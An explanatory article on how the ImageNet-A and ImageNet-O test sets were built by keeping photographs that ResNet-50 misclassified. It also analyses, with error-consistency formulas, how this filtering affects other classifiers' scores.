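# Adversarial filtering in natural image test sets: how ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O were made and what they measure

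## Image classifiers, test sets and the idea of filtering by a model's mistakes

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O are collections of unaltered photographs for testing image classifiers, programs that take in a picture and output the name of an object in it. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, and a later version of the paper added ImageNet-O. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs by running one widely used classifier, ResNet-50, on a much larger set of images and keeping some of those it failed on. ImageNet-A contains pictures that ResNet-50 put in the wrong class. ImageNet-O contains pictures of things outside all the classes ResNet-50 can name, which it still labelled with high confidence.

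Researchers call this way of building a dataset adversarial filtering. The filter model is the classifier whose mistakes determine which images are kept, and the candidate pool is the full set of images collected before filtering. The method produces hard tests with little effort, but the scores need careful interpretation. A photograph can end up in ImageNet-A because it would be hard for any classifier, or because it is hard for ResNet-50 in particular.

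### ImageNet-1K and how people score classifiers on it

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O are named after ImageNet, a database of about 14 million photographs organised by nouns from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. From 2010 to 2017 its makers ran a yearly competition on a subset with 1,000 classes, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how they built it. The 2012 version, which is still in use, is called ImageNet-1K. It has 1,281,167 training images, from which a model learns, and 50,000 validation images, 50 per class, on which researchers measure how well it learned. The organisers kept the labels of another 100,000 test images private, so most papers report validation results. The classes include bananas, school buses and 120 breeds of dog.

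The team collected candidates by typing each class name and its synonyms into image search engines, in English and other languages such as Chinese and Italian. It then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture showed the object. When the team rechecked 1,500 test images by hand, it found five labelling errors. It told workers to accept pictures with clutter or with the object half hidden. Still, a picture got in only if a convincing majority recognised the object, and a search for "toaster" tends to return pictures taken to show a toaster.

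Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which a model's highest-ranked class is correct. The competition used a more lenient score, top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the correct class is not among the model's five highest-ranked classes. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning entries' top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human. The organisers then retired the classification contest. Work on ImageNet-A mostly reports top-1 accuracy.

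A classifier outputs more than a name. It computes one score $z_i$ for each class $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model has only three classes and gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Researchers use the largest, called the maximum softmax probability, as the model's confidence. This confidence need not match how often the model is right. For example, ResNet-50 labelled one candle in ImageNet-A a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence. Because the probabilities must add up to 1 across the model's classes, a photograph of something outside those classes still gets a class and a confidence, which is the weakness ImageNet-O targets.

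### ResNet-50, vision transformers and CLIP

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, a type that slides small grids of learned weights, often 3 pixels by 3, across the image. Each layer computes patterns from neighbouring patches of the layer below, progressing roughly from edges to textures to parts of objects. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, designed the ResNet family because adding layers to a plain network made it less accurate, even on its training images. On the ImageNet validation images, a plain 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for an 18-layer one. They added each block's input to its output, so that a block computes $F(x) + x$ and only has to learn the difference $F(x)$. This change reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%. Hendrycks and colleagues based their filter on the 50-layer version because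 it was widely used and competitive.

A vision transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2020, divides the image into square patches and uses a mechanism called attention to let each patch use information from every other patch, starting in the first layer. It has a much weaker built-in preference for nearby pixels than a convolutional network does.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can use either a ResNet or a vision transformer to process images. It differs from standard ImageNet classifiers mainly in its training data, which is about 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a caption, and training makes the lists more similar for matching pairs and less similar for the rest. To classify a photograph without training on ImageNet's labels, a user writes a caption for each class, such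 as "a photo of a banana", and picks the class whose caption has the list most similar to the photograph's.

A deeper ResNet is similar to ResNet-50, a vision transformer trained on the same images is less similar, and a CLIP model with a transformer image encoder is less similar still. Comparing their results on a filtered test set is one way to work out whether its images are hard for classifiers in general or mainly for models like ResNet-50.

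### Three ways to build a harder test

A distribution shift is any difference between the images a model trained on and those in the test. Researchers who want a harder test create such a shift on purpose.

Researchers can test a classifier on altered versions of existing images. ImageNet-C, for example, applies 75 computer-generated corruptions, such as noise, blur and artificial fog. An adversarial perturbation is an alteration designed to cause errors. Starting from a photograph $x$ with label $y$, an algorithm searches for an image $x'$ that makes the model's loss $L(x', y)$, its training measure of error, as large as possible without changing any pixel value by more than a small $\varepsilon$. A common limit is 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. People barely notice the alteration, but the classifier's answer changes. Altered images are convenient because they keep the original's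 correct label, but critics question their realism. Hendrycks and colleagues take up an argument by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that real attackers are often free to submit any picture they like. Such an attacker has no reason to stay within $\varepsilon$ of an existing image, and could find a photograph that the classifier already gets wrong.

Researchers can also create an unfiltered shift by collecting new photographs without using any model's errors to choose them. For ImageNetV2, they repeated ImageNet's collection procedure, and for ObjectNet, they had people photograph household objects from unusual angles.

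Or they can collect a great many photographs and keep those that a model fails on. With candidate pool $P$ and filter model $f$, the filtered set is

$$D_f = \{(x, y) \in P : f(x) \neq y\}$$

The subscript identifies the model because using a different model would produce a different set from the same pool. Each image in the set is a natural adversarial example, meaning an unmodified image that was selected because a classifier gets it wrong.

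### Why high scores stopped being convincing

Filtering became attractive around 2018 and 2019 because researchers had begun to distrust good results on ordinary test photographs. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2, they could match the difficulty of the original test only by choosing the images that Mechanical Turk workers found easiest. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded from this that ImageNet's test photographs are mostly simple close-ups. They also cited classifiers built by Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge that had no information about where in the picture each region lay. These classifiers still did competitively on ImageNet, which suggests that doing well on the test doesn't require much grasp of shape.

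A related worry is that classifiers may rely on shortcuts, which are cues that accompany the right answer in a dataset without being part of what makes it right. *Natural Adversarial Examples* gives the example of cows, which tend to be photographed in green pasture, so a model can do well on "cow" by detecting grass. An ordinary test set won't expose this, because its photographs come from the same sources as the training photographs and have the same grass in them. Photographs of cows in unusual places, such as on a beach, would show whether a model is detecting the cow or the grass, but a random sample contains few of them.

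Filtering finds such pictures without anyone having to guess the shortcut beforehand. If the filter model relies on grass to recognise cows, it classifies cows in pasture correctly, so filtering removes those pictures and leaves a higher proportion of cows in other places. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) argued in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* that methods targeting one known bias at a time can reach only the biases researchers can recognise and list. But filtering may also leave a higher proportion of blurry cows, cows with the wrong label and cows that look like something else. It does not separate these from the informative failures, so someone has to look at the pictures afterwards.

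### From face detectors to filtered test sets

The idea of selecting examples by a model's mistakes is older than deep learning. In *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, Sung and Poggio (1994) set out to train a program to distinguish small image windows that contained a face from those that didn't. They had few faces but a practically unlimited supply of non-faces, since nearly any square of any picture would do. So they trained the detector with a small set of non-faces, ran it over random images, added its false alarms to the training set, and trained it again. They called this a "boot-strap" strategy. The final training set had 47,316 patterns, of which 4,150 were faces. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Sung's later thesis, *Learning and Example Selection for Object and Pattern Detection* (1996), as the origin of adversarial filtering.

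The strategy spread through object detection under the name hard negative mining, as Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick recount in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (2016). In this task, background regions can outnumber objects by 100,000 to one, and nearly all of them are easy to classify. The paper's own variant picks, at every training step, the regions on which the network currently has the highest loss. All of this work used hard examples, such as a detector's false alarms, to improve the detector through training, not to measure how good it was.

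Language researchers used the trick to build whole benchmarks. In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) named the method adversarial filtering. SWAG has 113,000 multiple-choice questions, each with the beginning of a scene from a video caption and four possible continuations. In earlier datasets of this sort, the people who wrote the answers left stylistic traces, such as typical lengths and favourite words, which a model could exploit while ignoring the question. Zellers and colleagues instead used a language model to generate 1,023 wrong endings per caption. They trained a group of simple classifiers on part of the data to tell real endings from generated ones. In the rest of the data, they replaced wrong endings that the classifiers detected with ones that the classifiers missed, then repeated the process on a fresh split until the classifiers did little better than chance. Human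 checkers removed endings that were gibberish or too plausible. People answered 88% of the questions correctly, while the models of the time answered less than 60% correctly.

That gap closed within months, when the language model BERT passed 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the dataset with a better text generator and used BERT as the filter. People scored 95.6% on the new dataset and the large version of BERT scored 47.3%, while random guessing would score 25%. BERT still outscored the other models, even though the test was designed to defeat it and most of the others had not been used in the filtering.

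In July 2019 Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, dropped the generated text and filtered questions that people had written. A WinoGrande question has a gap in a sentence and two candidate nouns to fill it, and the right choice is supposed to take common sense. Their algorithm, AFLite, works as follows:

1. It represents each question by numbers taken from RoBERTa, another language model.
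2. It trains 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a random 10,000 questions, and has each one answer the questions left out of its training.
3. It scores every question by the fraction of those answers that are correct.
4. It deletes up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions, provided they score at least 75%, and starts again.

Filtering reduced WinoGrande from about 47,000 questions to 12,282. People scored 94.0% on it, while the best models scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how much training data they had. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that a later system scored 91.2%, despite what it describes as little progress in commonsense reasoning. If that is right, a filter removes the shortcuts that one kind of model can find but leaves others.

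ImageNet-A appeared that same month, with 7,500 photographs that had passed both a ResNet-50 filter and a manual check. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it was the first image dataset made with adversarial filtering. Like AFLite, their procedure only deletes examples, but it selects them differently. AFLite repeatedly retrains its classifiers on the dataset being filtered, so it removes examples that can be predicted from others in that dataset. The ImageNet-A procedure uses a ResNet-50 trained before filtering began and removes the images that this model already classifies correctly.

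ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O may exaggerate the difficulty for models similar to the one used to filter them. ResNet-50 scores close to zero on ImageNet-A because Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image it classified correctly, and similar models may also score lower as a result. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) raises the general concern that a dataset that targets one model may be unduly hard for one class of models and not for others. This penalty need not decide the ranking, since the model used to filter HellaSwag still scored highest on it. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet can already show that classifiers lose accuracy on new photographs, without favouring or penalising any particular model, so the case for filtering depends on whether it reveals failures that they miss.

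## How the ImageNet-A photographs were selected

ResNet-50's errors only partly determined which photographs went into ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues first chose which classes to test and where to get photographs. After removing the photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they reduced the remaining set twice, once by a rule and once by hand. Each of these choices affects what a score on the final 7,500 photographs means.

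### Choosing 200 of the 1,000 classes

People also confuse many of the classes in ImageNet-1K, so mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier is more forgivable than mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore picked 200 classes among which most confusions would be egregious. They left out rare classes such as "snow leopard", classes that had changed a lot since 2012 such as "iPod", broad classes such as "spiral", and classes that usually form the backdrop of a picture, such as "valley". They also avoided groups of classes that tend to overlap, such as honeycomb, bee, bee house and bee eater.

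The final list still has a few similar classes that a model could confuse without making an egregious error. They include the common iguana and the agama, which are both lizards, and three kinds of butterfly.

The 200 selected classes are easier to tell apart than ImageNet's full 1,000. Ordinary classifiers usually label more than 90% of regular ImageNet photographs from these 200 classes correctly. This is the right baseline for an ImageNet-A score, because accuracy on all 1,000 classes also counts confusions between similar classes, such as different breeds of terrier.

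In *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues print two different lists of classes, both labeled as ImageNet-A's. The first is probably a mistake, since it includes the snow leopard. The second matches the list in the 2019 preprint.

### Where the photographs came from

ImageNet's own test set had too few photographs to filter. Each class has only 50, so if a classifier labels more than 90% of them correctly, fewer than five remain after filtering. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some classes would have had no images left after the first round.

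ImageNet-A's makers found candidate photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, a website with millions of animal photographs labelled by its users. They found them through users' labels and tags, whereas ImageNet's makers had paid several people to vote on each picture.

The candidate pool differed from ImageNet before any model was used to filter it. Someone who photographs an insect to record a sighting may take a different picture from someone who wants a nice portrait of it. A classifier might do worse on pictures taken to record sightings, whichever model did the filtering, and a score on ImageNet-A combines any such effect with the effect of the filter.

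Li, Li and colleagues (2021) warn in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* that extra training data from the internet may come from similar sources to ImageNet-A's images. A model trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures could have seen some of the test photographs, which would inflate its score.

### Filtering with two ResNet-50s

Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 models, both trained on ImageNet-1K. They trained one further on only the 200 ImageNet-A classes. They left the other unchanged, but computed its softmax over only the 200 of its 1,000 outputs that correspond to those classes.

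This restriction prevents some unfair errors. For instance, ImageNet-1K has a class for damselflies, which look a lot like dragonflies, but ImageNet-A doesn't include it. With all 1,000 outputs, ResNet-50 might classify a dragonfly as a damselfly, and the photograph would count as an error. With 200 outputs it can't, and if "dragonfly" has the next-highest score, the photograph is removed from the pool.

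Each model classified ten crops of every photograph. In the usual version of this technique, the crops are the four corners, the centre, and the mirror image of each. Hendrycks and colleagues deleted a photograph if either model got any crop right, so a photograph had to produce twenty wrong answers to stay. They also deleted it if either model gave the correct class a probability above 15%. Writing $C$ for the set of 200 classes, $x_k$ for the $k$-th crop of photograph $x$, $y$ for its label and $p_m$ for the probabilities of model $m$, a photograph survived only if, for both models,

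$$\arg\max_{i \in C} \, p_m(i \mid x_k) \neq y \ \text{ for } k = 1, \dots, 10 \quad \text{and} \quad p_m(y \mid x) \leq 0.15$$

They do not specify whether the 15% applies to each crop or to an average over the ten.

The 15% rule was meant to make the failures resemble those from an adversarial attack, after which a model typically gives the true class a low probability. Suppose ResNet-50 is given a photograph of a candle and assigns 40% to "jack-o'-lantern" and 35% to "candle". An ordinary test would count this as an error, but the rule removes the photograph. ImageNet-A therefore leaves out ResNet-50's near misses, which a slightly better model would be most likely to get right. Models probably score lower on it than they would on a random sample of ResNet-50's errors.

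The rule limits the model's confidence in the right answer but does not require any confidence in a wrong one. A photograph stays even if the model spreads its probability over dozens of wrong classes, so ImageNet-A can contain low-confidence errors as well as high-confidence ones. Li and colleagues describe the procedure as deleting images that ResNet-50 misclassified with low confidence, but the published rule does not require this.

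### The cap on repeated mistakes

ResNet-50 makes some mistakes far more often than most, such as confusing Persian cats and lynxes. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a wide variety of errors, so they made a shortlist that included each type of confusion at most 15 times.

Because the shortlist was capped at 15 photographs for each confusion, ImageNet-A can't be used to find out which mistakes ResNet-50 makes most often. If the model misclassified 600 Persian cats as lynxes and 10 as candles, the shortlist would include 15 of the cats mistaken for lynxes and all 10 of those mistaken for candles. The cap also makes it harder to raise the score by fixing only one kind of mistake. A model that stopped making one of these confusions would classify at most 15 more of the 7,500 photographs correctly, a gain of 0.2 percentage points.

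The counts for the dragonfly class show how much each step removed:

| Stage | Photographs left | Share of the download |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | 100% |
| After the first filter | 8,925 | 11% |
| On the shortlist | 1,452 | 1.8% |
| Chosen by hand | 80 | 0.1% |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the first step only as "a basic filter". *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, specifies that the filter used ResNet-50. If so, the model recognised most of these dragonflies in at least one crop. Its normal error rate on this pool was probably higher than the 11%, because ordinary tests use one crop, and ten crops give a model more chances to get a photograph right.

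The shortlist must also contain some strange mistakes, because ResNet-50 confused dragonflies with almost half of the other 199 classes. With at most 15 photographs per confusion, the 1,452 dragonfly photographs must cover at least 97 different wrong answers. Under this cap, a mistake that happened a dozen times can fill nearly as many places on the shortlist as one that happened thousands of times.

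Filtering also concentrates labelling errors, because a model that correctly disagrees with a wrong tag is counted as having failed. If 1% of the downloaded dragonfly photographs, or about 814, actually showed something else, ResNet-50 would rarely answer "dragonfly" for them, so nearly all of them would survive the first filter. They would then make up about 9% of the 8,925 photographs left. The 1% is hypothetical, but the same thing happens with any error rate.

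### Selection by hand

Graduate students made the final selection over several months. According to Basart, they memorised the classes so they could spot photographs that belonged to more than one. Many of ImageNet's own test images do, and the usual ways of collecting labels don't reliably catch them. The students looked for "high-quality" images, which Basart defines as showing a single, recognisable instance of the target class.

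But a photograph could meet this standard and still be left out. The students chose 80 dragonfly photographs from the shortlist, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that hundreds more could have been chosen. They give no rule for choosing among valid photographs. The students may have preferred striking mistakes, clear pictures, or variety, and each preference would produce a somewhat different test. Class sizes also vary. The average is 37.5 photographs, so the dragonfly class counts more than twice as much toward overall accuracy as an average class.

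The filter selected for photographs that are hard for ResNet-50, and the students selected for ones that people can recognise. The 7,500 photographs are therefore not a random sample of the pictures people take, or even of the pictures ResNet-50 gets wrong. The students should mostly have thrown out photographs that neither people nor ResNet-50 can recognise because they are too blurry or the animal is a speck in the distance.

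A later project by Li and colleagues gives an idea of how well the check worked. Ten volunteers, each assigned 20 classes, drew boxes around the objects in all 7,500 photographs. The researchers dropped 127 photographs (1.7%) because these showed objects from several classes or because the volunteers couldn't find the object even when they knew the label. One "ambulance" photograph had no ambulance in it, and the slices in one "cucumber" photograph were an eye mask. Another photograph showed a pug and a Rottweiler, which are both ImageNet-A classes. The volunteers were asked to draw boxes, not audit labels, so they may have missed some errors. Still, the students seem to have removed most of the bad labels that the filter let through. An error rate of around 2% can't explain why a model scores 5%, though it would matter for comparing models that score above 95%.

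### A harsher filter than the ones for language

Basart contrasts this procedure, which keeps only the hardest examples, with adversarial filtering in language research, which removed only the easiest. AFLite, for example, kept any WinoGrande question that its classifiers got right less than 75% of the time, whereas one right answer out of twenty was enough to remove a photograph from ImageNet-A.

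WinoGrande kept about 26% of its questions, while the automatic steps for ImageNet-A kept 1.8% of the dragonflies, partly because photographs of dragonflies were already available and people had to write WinoGrande's questions. Scores on the two test sets also mean different things. WinoGrande still has questions of middling difficulty for its filter, so a score on it describes how a model does once the most predictable questions are gone. ImageNet-A has no photographs of middling difficulty for ResNet-50, and a model with a given score on it could have any of many different accuracies on the other 98% of the pool.

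### How well people do on ImageNet-A

A low score is more informative about classifiers if people find the same photographs easy. In the conference version of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. They give this figure in a single sentence and do not explain, in the paper or the supplement, how many people took part, how many photographs they saw or how much practice they had. Basart omits the estimate.

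The hand selection would raise any measure of human accuracy on ImageNet-A, because the students kept photographs in which they could recognise a class they already knew to look for. It is harder to choose among 200 names without seeing the label, but the students had already removed the photographs that people find most difficult.

The closest thing to an independent check comes from Li and colleagues, who tested people on a modified set called ImageNet-A-Plus. To make it, they cropped the photographs around the objects, dropped those with very small objects, and filtered the crops again with a ResNet-50, which left 3,286 photographs. They trained four adults on three ordinary ImageNet photographs per class, tested them on 200 ordinary validation photographs, and excluded two who scored below 90%. The other two scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 photographs from ImageNet-A-Plus. Both were wrong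 on 8% of the photographs.

The changes to the photographs could raise or lower these scores. Cropping makes the object larger and removes distractions, which should help people. The second filter removes photographs that became easy for ResNet-50 after cropping, and some of those were probably easy for people too. With only two participants, differences in skill also matter. The people who made ImageNet-A had spent months with its classes and could plausibly reach 90%, while someone with brief training might score closer to 80%.

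This uncertainty about human accuracy hardly matters for judging ResNet-50, which scores near zero, but it matters more for the best models. Li and colleagues mention a classifier that had already reached 83.7% on ImageNet-A with extra training data. The estimate of 90% doesn't settle whether that is better or worse than a person, because the answer depends on the person.

### How far the photographs are from ImageNet

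Hendrycks and colleagues also report a measure of how different ImageNet-A looks from ImageNet, the Fréchet Inception Distance. Researchers mostly use it to judge programs that generate images. A classifier called Inception converts each image into a long list of numbers, known as features. For each of the two collections, one then computes the average $\mu$ of the features and their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how they vary together. The distance is

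$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The distance between two collections of images is zero when they have the same averages and covariances. It is about 50 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet, compared with about 1 between ImageNet's splits, the subsets its makers divided it into.

The distance of 50 between ImageNet and ImageNet-A is decent evidence of a distribution shift, since it would be surprising if ImageNet-A were a set of ordinary ImageNet photographs with bad luck in the labelling. But the websites, the filter, the cap, the students and the uneven number of photographs per class all influenced the distance, so it doesn't show where the shift comes from. Separating the effect of the websites from that of the filter would require measuring the distance between ImageNet and the unfiltered candidate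 pool. The closer that distance was to 50, the more of the shift would be due to iNaturalist and Flickr rather than to the selection.

The choice of Inception complicates this further because it is a convolutional network like ResNet-50, and the standard version was trained on ImageNet-1K. Photographs selected because one such network misclassifies them may well produce unusual features in another, even if a person would find nothing odd about them. The distance also tends to come out too high for small collections, and 7,500 images is a small number here, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 1 and 50.

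The distance also does not measure difficulty. Adding light grain to every ImageNet photograph could increase the distance a lot while leaving the objects easy to recognise. A set of photographs of cows on beaches might have a smaller distance but be much harder for a classifier.

### What changed between 2019 and 2021

ImageNet-A had 7,500 photographs from the same 200 classes in both the 2019 preprint and the 2021 conference paper, but the stated reasons for making it changed.

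In the preprint, Hendrycks and colleagues thanked Ludwig Schmidt for initially suggesting that they collect natural instances of common corruptions such as blur. They presented ImageNet-A as a counterpart to adversarial perturbations and argued that natural adversarial examples were in some sense harder, because classifiers trained to resist perturbations scored better on perturbed images than any classifier they tried scored on ImageNet-A. A pre-conference version describes the aim as measuring worst-case performance on naturally occurring images.

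The procedure only partly fits that aim. An attacker who found that a model mistakes Persian cats for lynxes would exploit that error repeatedly, but the cap removes most examples of it. ImageNet-A is better at showing how many kinds of mistakes ResNet-50 makes than how badly someone could exploit one of them.

In the abstract of the 2021 conference paper, Hendrycks and colleagues instead emphasize shortcuts, describing filtering as a way to create datasets with "limited spurious cues". This description fits the method better, but the filter limits only cues that help the model. If a background leads ResNet-50 to the wrong answer, the filter keeps the photograph, so misleading cues may be more common in ImageNet-A than in the pool.

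An earlier version claimed that nobody had applied adversarial filtering to image tasks. Basart limits this claim to collecting image datasets and credits the technique to Sung. An earlier abstract called the gains from better network designs "mild", but the conference abstract calls such designs a promising path towards robust models.

The conference abstract adds that the photographs reveal weaknesses that computer vision models share. The selection procedure can't establish this by itself, because the only models it used were two copies of ResNet-50.

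## What selecting on one model's errors does to everyone's scores

The two ResNet-50s used to filter ImageNet-A misclassify essentially every photograph in it. That would be true whether they had classified 50% or 99% of the candidate pool correctly, because a better filter model would only have left fewer photographs. Their score on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't measure how good they are. Any other model's score depends both on how good that model is and on how often it fails on the same images as ResNet-50.

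### Predicting another model's score

Take the simplest possible filter, in which one model $f$ classifies each photograph once and only its mistakes stay in the set. Let $a_f$ be the share of the pool that $f$ gets right and $a_g$ the share that another model $g$ gets right. The filter removes every photograph that both models get right. The rest of $g$'s correct answers, divided by the share of the pool that survives, give its score on the filtered set:

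$$P(g \text{ right} \mid f \text{ wrong}) = \frac{a_g - P(\text{both right})}{1 - a_f}$$

The two accuracies don't determine this score. If each model gets 75% of the pool right, the images they both get right could make up anywhere from 50% to 75% of the pool, and $g$ could score anywhere from 100% down to 0%.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of this overlap called error consistency. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic social scientists use for agreement between raters. Let $c_{obs}$ be the share of images on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{exp}$ the share one would expect if their errors were independent:

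$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = a_f a_g + (1-a_f)(1-a_g)$$

A kappa of 0 means the models' errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and a kappa of 1 means the models fail on exactly the same images.

Now suppose both models have the same accuracy $a$. Then $c_{obs} = 1 - 2a + 2P(\text{both right})$ and $c_{exp} = 1 - 2a + 2a^2$. Substituting these into the definition of kappa gives $P(\text{both right}) = a^2 + \kappa a(1-a)$, and the formula for $g$'s score simplifies to

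$$P(g \text{ right} \mid f \text{ wrong}) = (1-\kappa)\,a$$

With $a = 0.75$, a model scores 75% if its errors are independent of the filter model's errors, the same as it would without filtering. It scores 30% if kappa is 0.6, and 0% if the two models' errors are identical.

A result in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) makes the rule more intuitive. Klein, Meyen and colleagues prove that when two models are equally accurate, kappa is the share of answers one model would have to copy from the other if it answered the rest independently. On the filtered set, every copied answer is wrong, and $g$ is right at its usual rate on the remaining $1-\kappa$ of the photographs.

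If the accuracies differ, the same algebra gives

$$P(g \text{ right} \mid f \text{ wrong}) = a_g - \kappa\,\frac{a_f + a_g - 2a_f a_g}{2(1-a_f)}$$

A gap in accuracy also limits how high kappa can be, because the better model must be right on some images that the worse one misses. For example, if $f$ classifies 75% of the pool correctly and $g$ classifies 85% correctly, $g$ can't score below 40% on the filtered set. So under this simple filter, scores must rise once models are clearly better than the filter model.

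Researchers cannot use the filtered set to measure kappa between a model and the filter model, because the filter model gets every image in it wrong. Klein and colleagues point out that kappa is zero whenever one of the two models is always wrong, however the other one does. Researchers have to measure it on the unfiltered pool or on a substitute such as ImageNet's validation images.

### How often networks fail on the same images

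The value of 0.6 in the example is realistic. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers, or 2,145 pairs, with an average accuracy of 75.6%. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. This gives a kappa of about 0.6. So if a typical model from this collection had filtered ImageNet's own test images, another typical model would have scored around 30% on the images that remained.

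Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) found in *Trivial or impossible* that kappa was about as high between networks of different designs as between networks of the same design. They trained a ResNet-18 many times, changing one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the order of the training images or the random starting weights. Kappa with the original network was around 0.7 whatever they changed. Switching to another architecture made about as much difference as allowing small random variations in how the graphics cards did their arithmetic.

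Meding and colleagues explain this by how difficulty is distributed in ImageNet. In a second comparison, they chose 11 models to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a CLIP model and a heavily compressed network. They called the 46.0% of validation images that at least 10 of the 11 models classified correctly "trivial", and the 11.5% that at least 10 got wrong "impossible". When they removed both groups, kappa fell close to zero for many pairs of models. This was partly because they had removed the images on which the models agreed, but a given pair could still have agreed on the rest.

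The pattern also holds for stranger images. Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 convolutional networks on line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Average kappa between networks ranged from 0.48 to 0.67 across the tests. Networks from the same family were somewhat more consistent, but the most consistent pair, with a kappa of 0.793, was a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-18, which differ in depth and wiring. Some of these tests used only 160 images, so small differences between pairs are unreliable. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for kappa can be 0.2 wide.

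On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, kappa was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. *LAION-C* (2025) reports higher values for newer models, from 0.15 to 0.45. At a kappa of 0.068, filtering by ResNet-50 would barely lower the score of an equally accurate person. This may partly explain why people score much higher than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, although ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs rather than line drawings or pictures with mixed-up textures.

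### Three layers in a filtered set

A photograph can pass the filter because it is hard for nearly every model, because it is hard for models with a similar design or training to the filtering model, or because of a quirk in the filtering model's particular weights. All three kinds of photograph count equally towards a score.

Published figures give a rough idea of how large each layer is when an ordinary model is used to filter ImageNet's own images. Among the 66 models that Mania and colleagues studied, the average model misclassified 24.4% of the images, and every model misclassified the same 4.7%. So about a fifth of a typical model's errors were on images that all 66 models got wrong.

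Random variation accounts for a similar share of the errors in the experiments by Meding and colleagues, whose networks were about 69% accurate. With a kappa of 0.7, a copy that differed only through random variation would correctly classify $(1-0.7) \times 69\%$, or about 21%, of the images the original got wrong.

The size of the layer that depends on design is less certain. It seems small in the ResNet-18 experiments, where changing the architecture hardly affected kappa. *Hidden Clones* (2026) finds a clearer effect among 17 models that answer questions about pictures. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) likewise finds lower error correlation across families of language models than within them. In both papers, models from different families still share many errors,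 and the 17 models in *Hidden Clones* were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

These layers are not sharply separate, and even if many models get an image wrong, they may not always do so. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten designs on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a normal photograph, and had each design label every pixel. In one round of training, all ten got 1,779 pixels wrong. After five rounds with different random choices, only 1,156 of those pixels had been mislabeled by every model every time. The errors on the other 35% were partly bad luck, even though all ten designs had made them in the same round.

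### Regression toward the mean

Bad luck affects the scores through regression toward the mean. If a teacher picks the students who did worst on a test and gives them another test, their average will usually rise even if they have learned nothing. Some of them did badly because they were having a bad day, and they are unlikely to all have another.

The same thing happens when someone retrains the filter model. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 photographs, every trained copy of one network design gets the same 600 right and the same 100 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 300. Each copy is 75% accurate on average, and two copies have a kappa of 0.6. If one copy filters the pool, the 100 impossible photographs and about 150 of the uncertain ones remain. The filter model scores 0% on these 250. A fresh copy gets about 75 right and scores about 30%, although it is no better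 on the full pool.

The fresh copy also misses about 150 of the uncertain photographs, but roughly half of those are not in the test, because the first copy got them right. The filter model's score therefore includes all of its chance errors, while every other model's score includes only the chance errors it shares with the filter model.

The filter model's score is therefore the wrong baseline for measuring progress. If someone changes the training method, retrains ResNet-50 and sees its score rise above zero, retraining with the original method would have produced some of that gain. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare training methods with a ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch, which scored 2.17%.

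### Why the real filter pushes scores lower

That 2.17% is far below what the simple rule predicts. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% of regular photographs from the 200 ImageNet-A classes right, and retrained copies of a network have a kappa of about 0.7. From these figures, the rule predicts a score of 27%. If accuracy on the candidate pool were only 70%, it would still predict 21%. Kappa would have to be about 0.98 for the rule to predict 2.17%.

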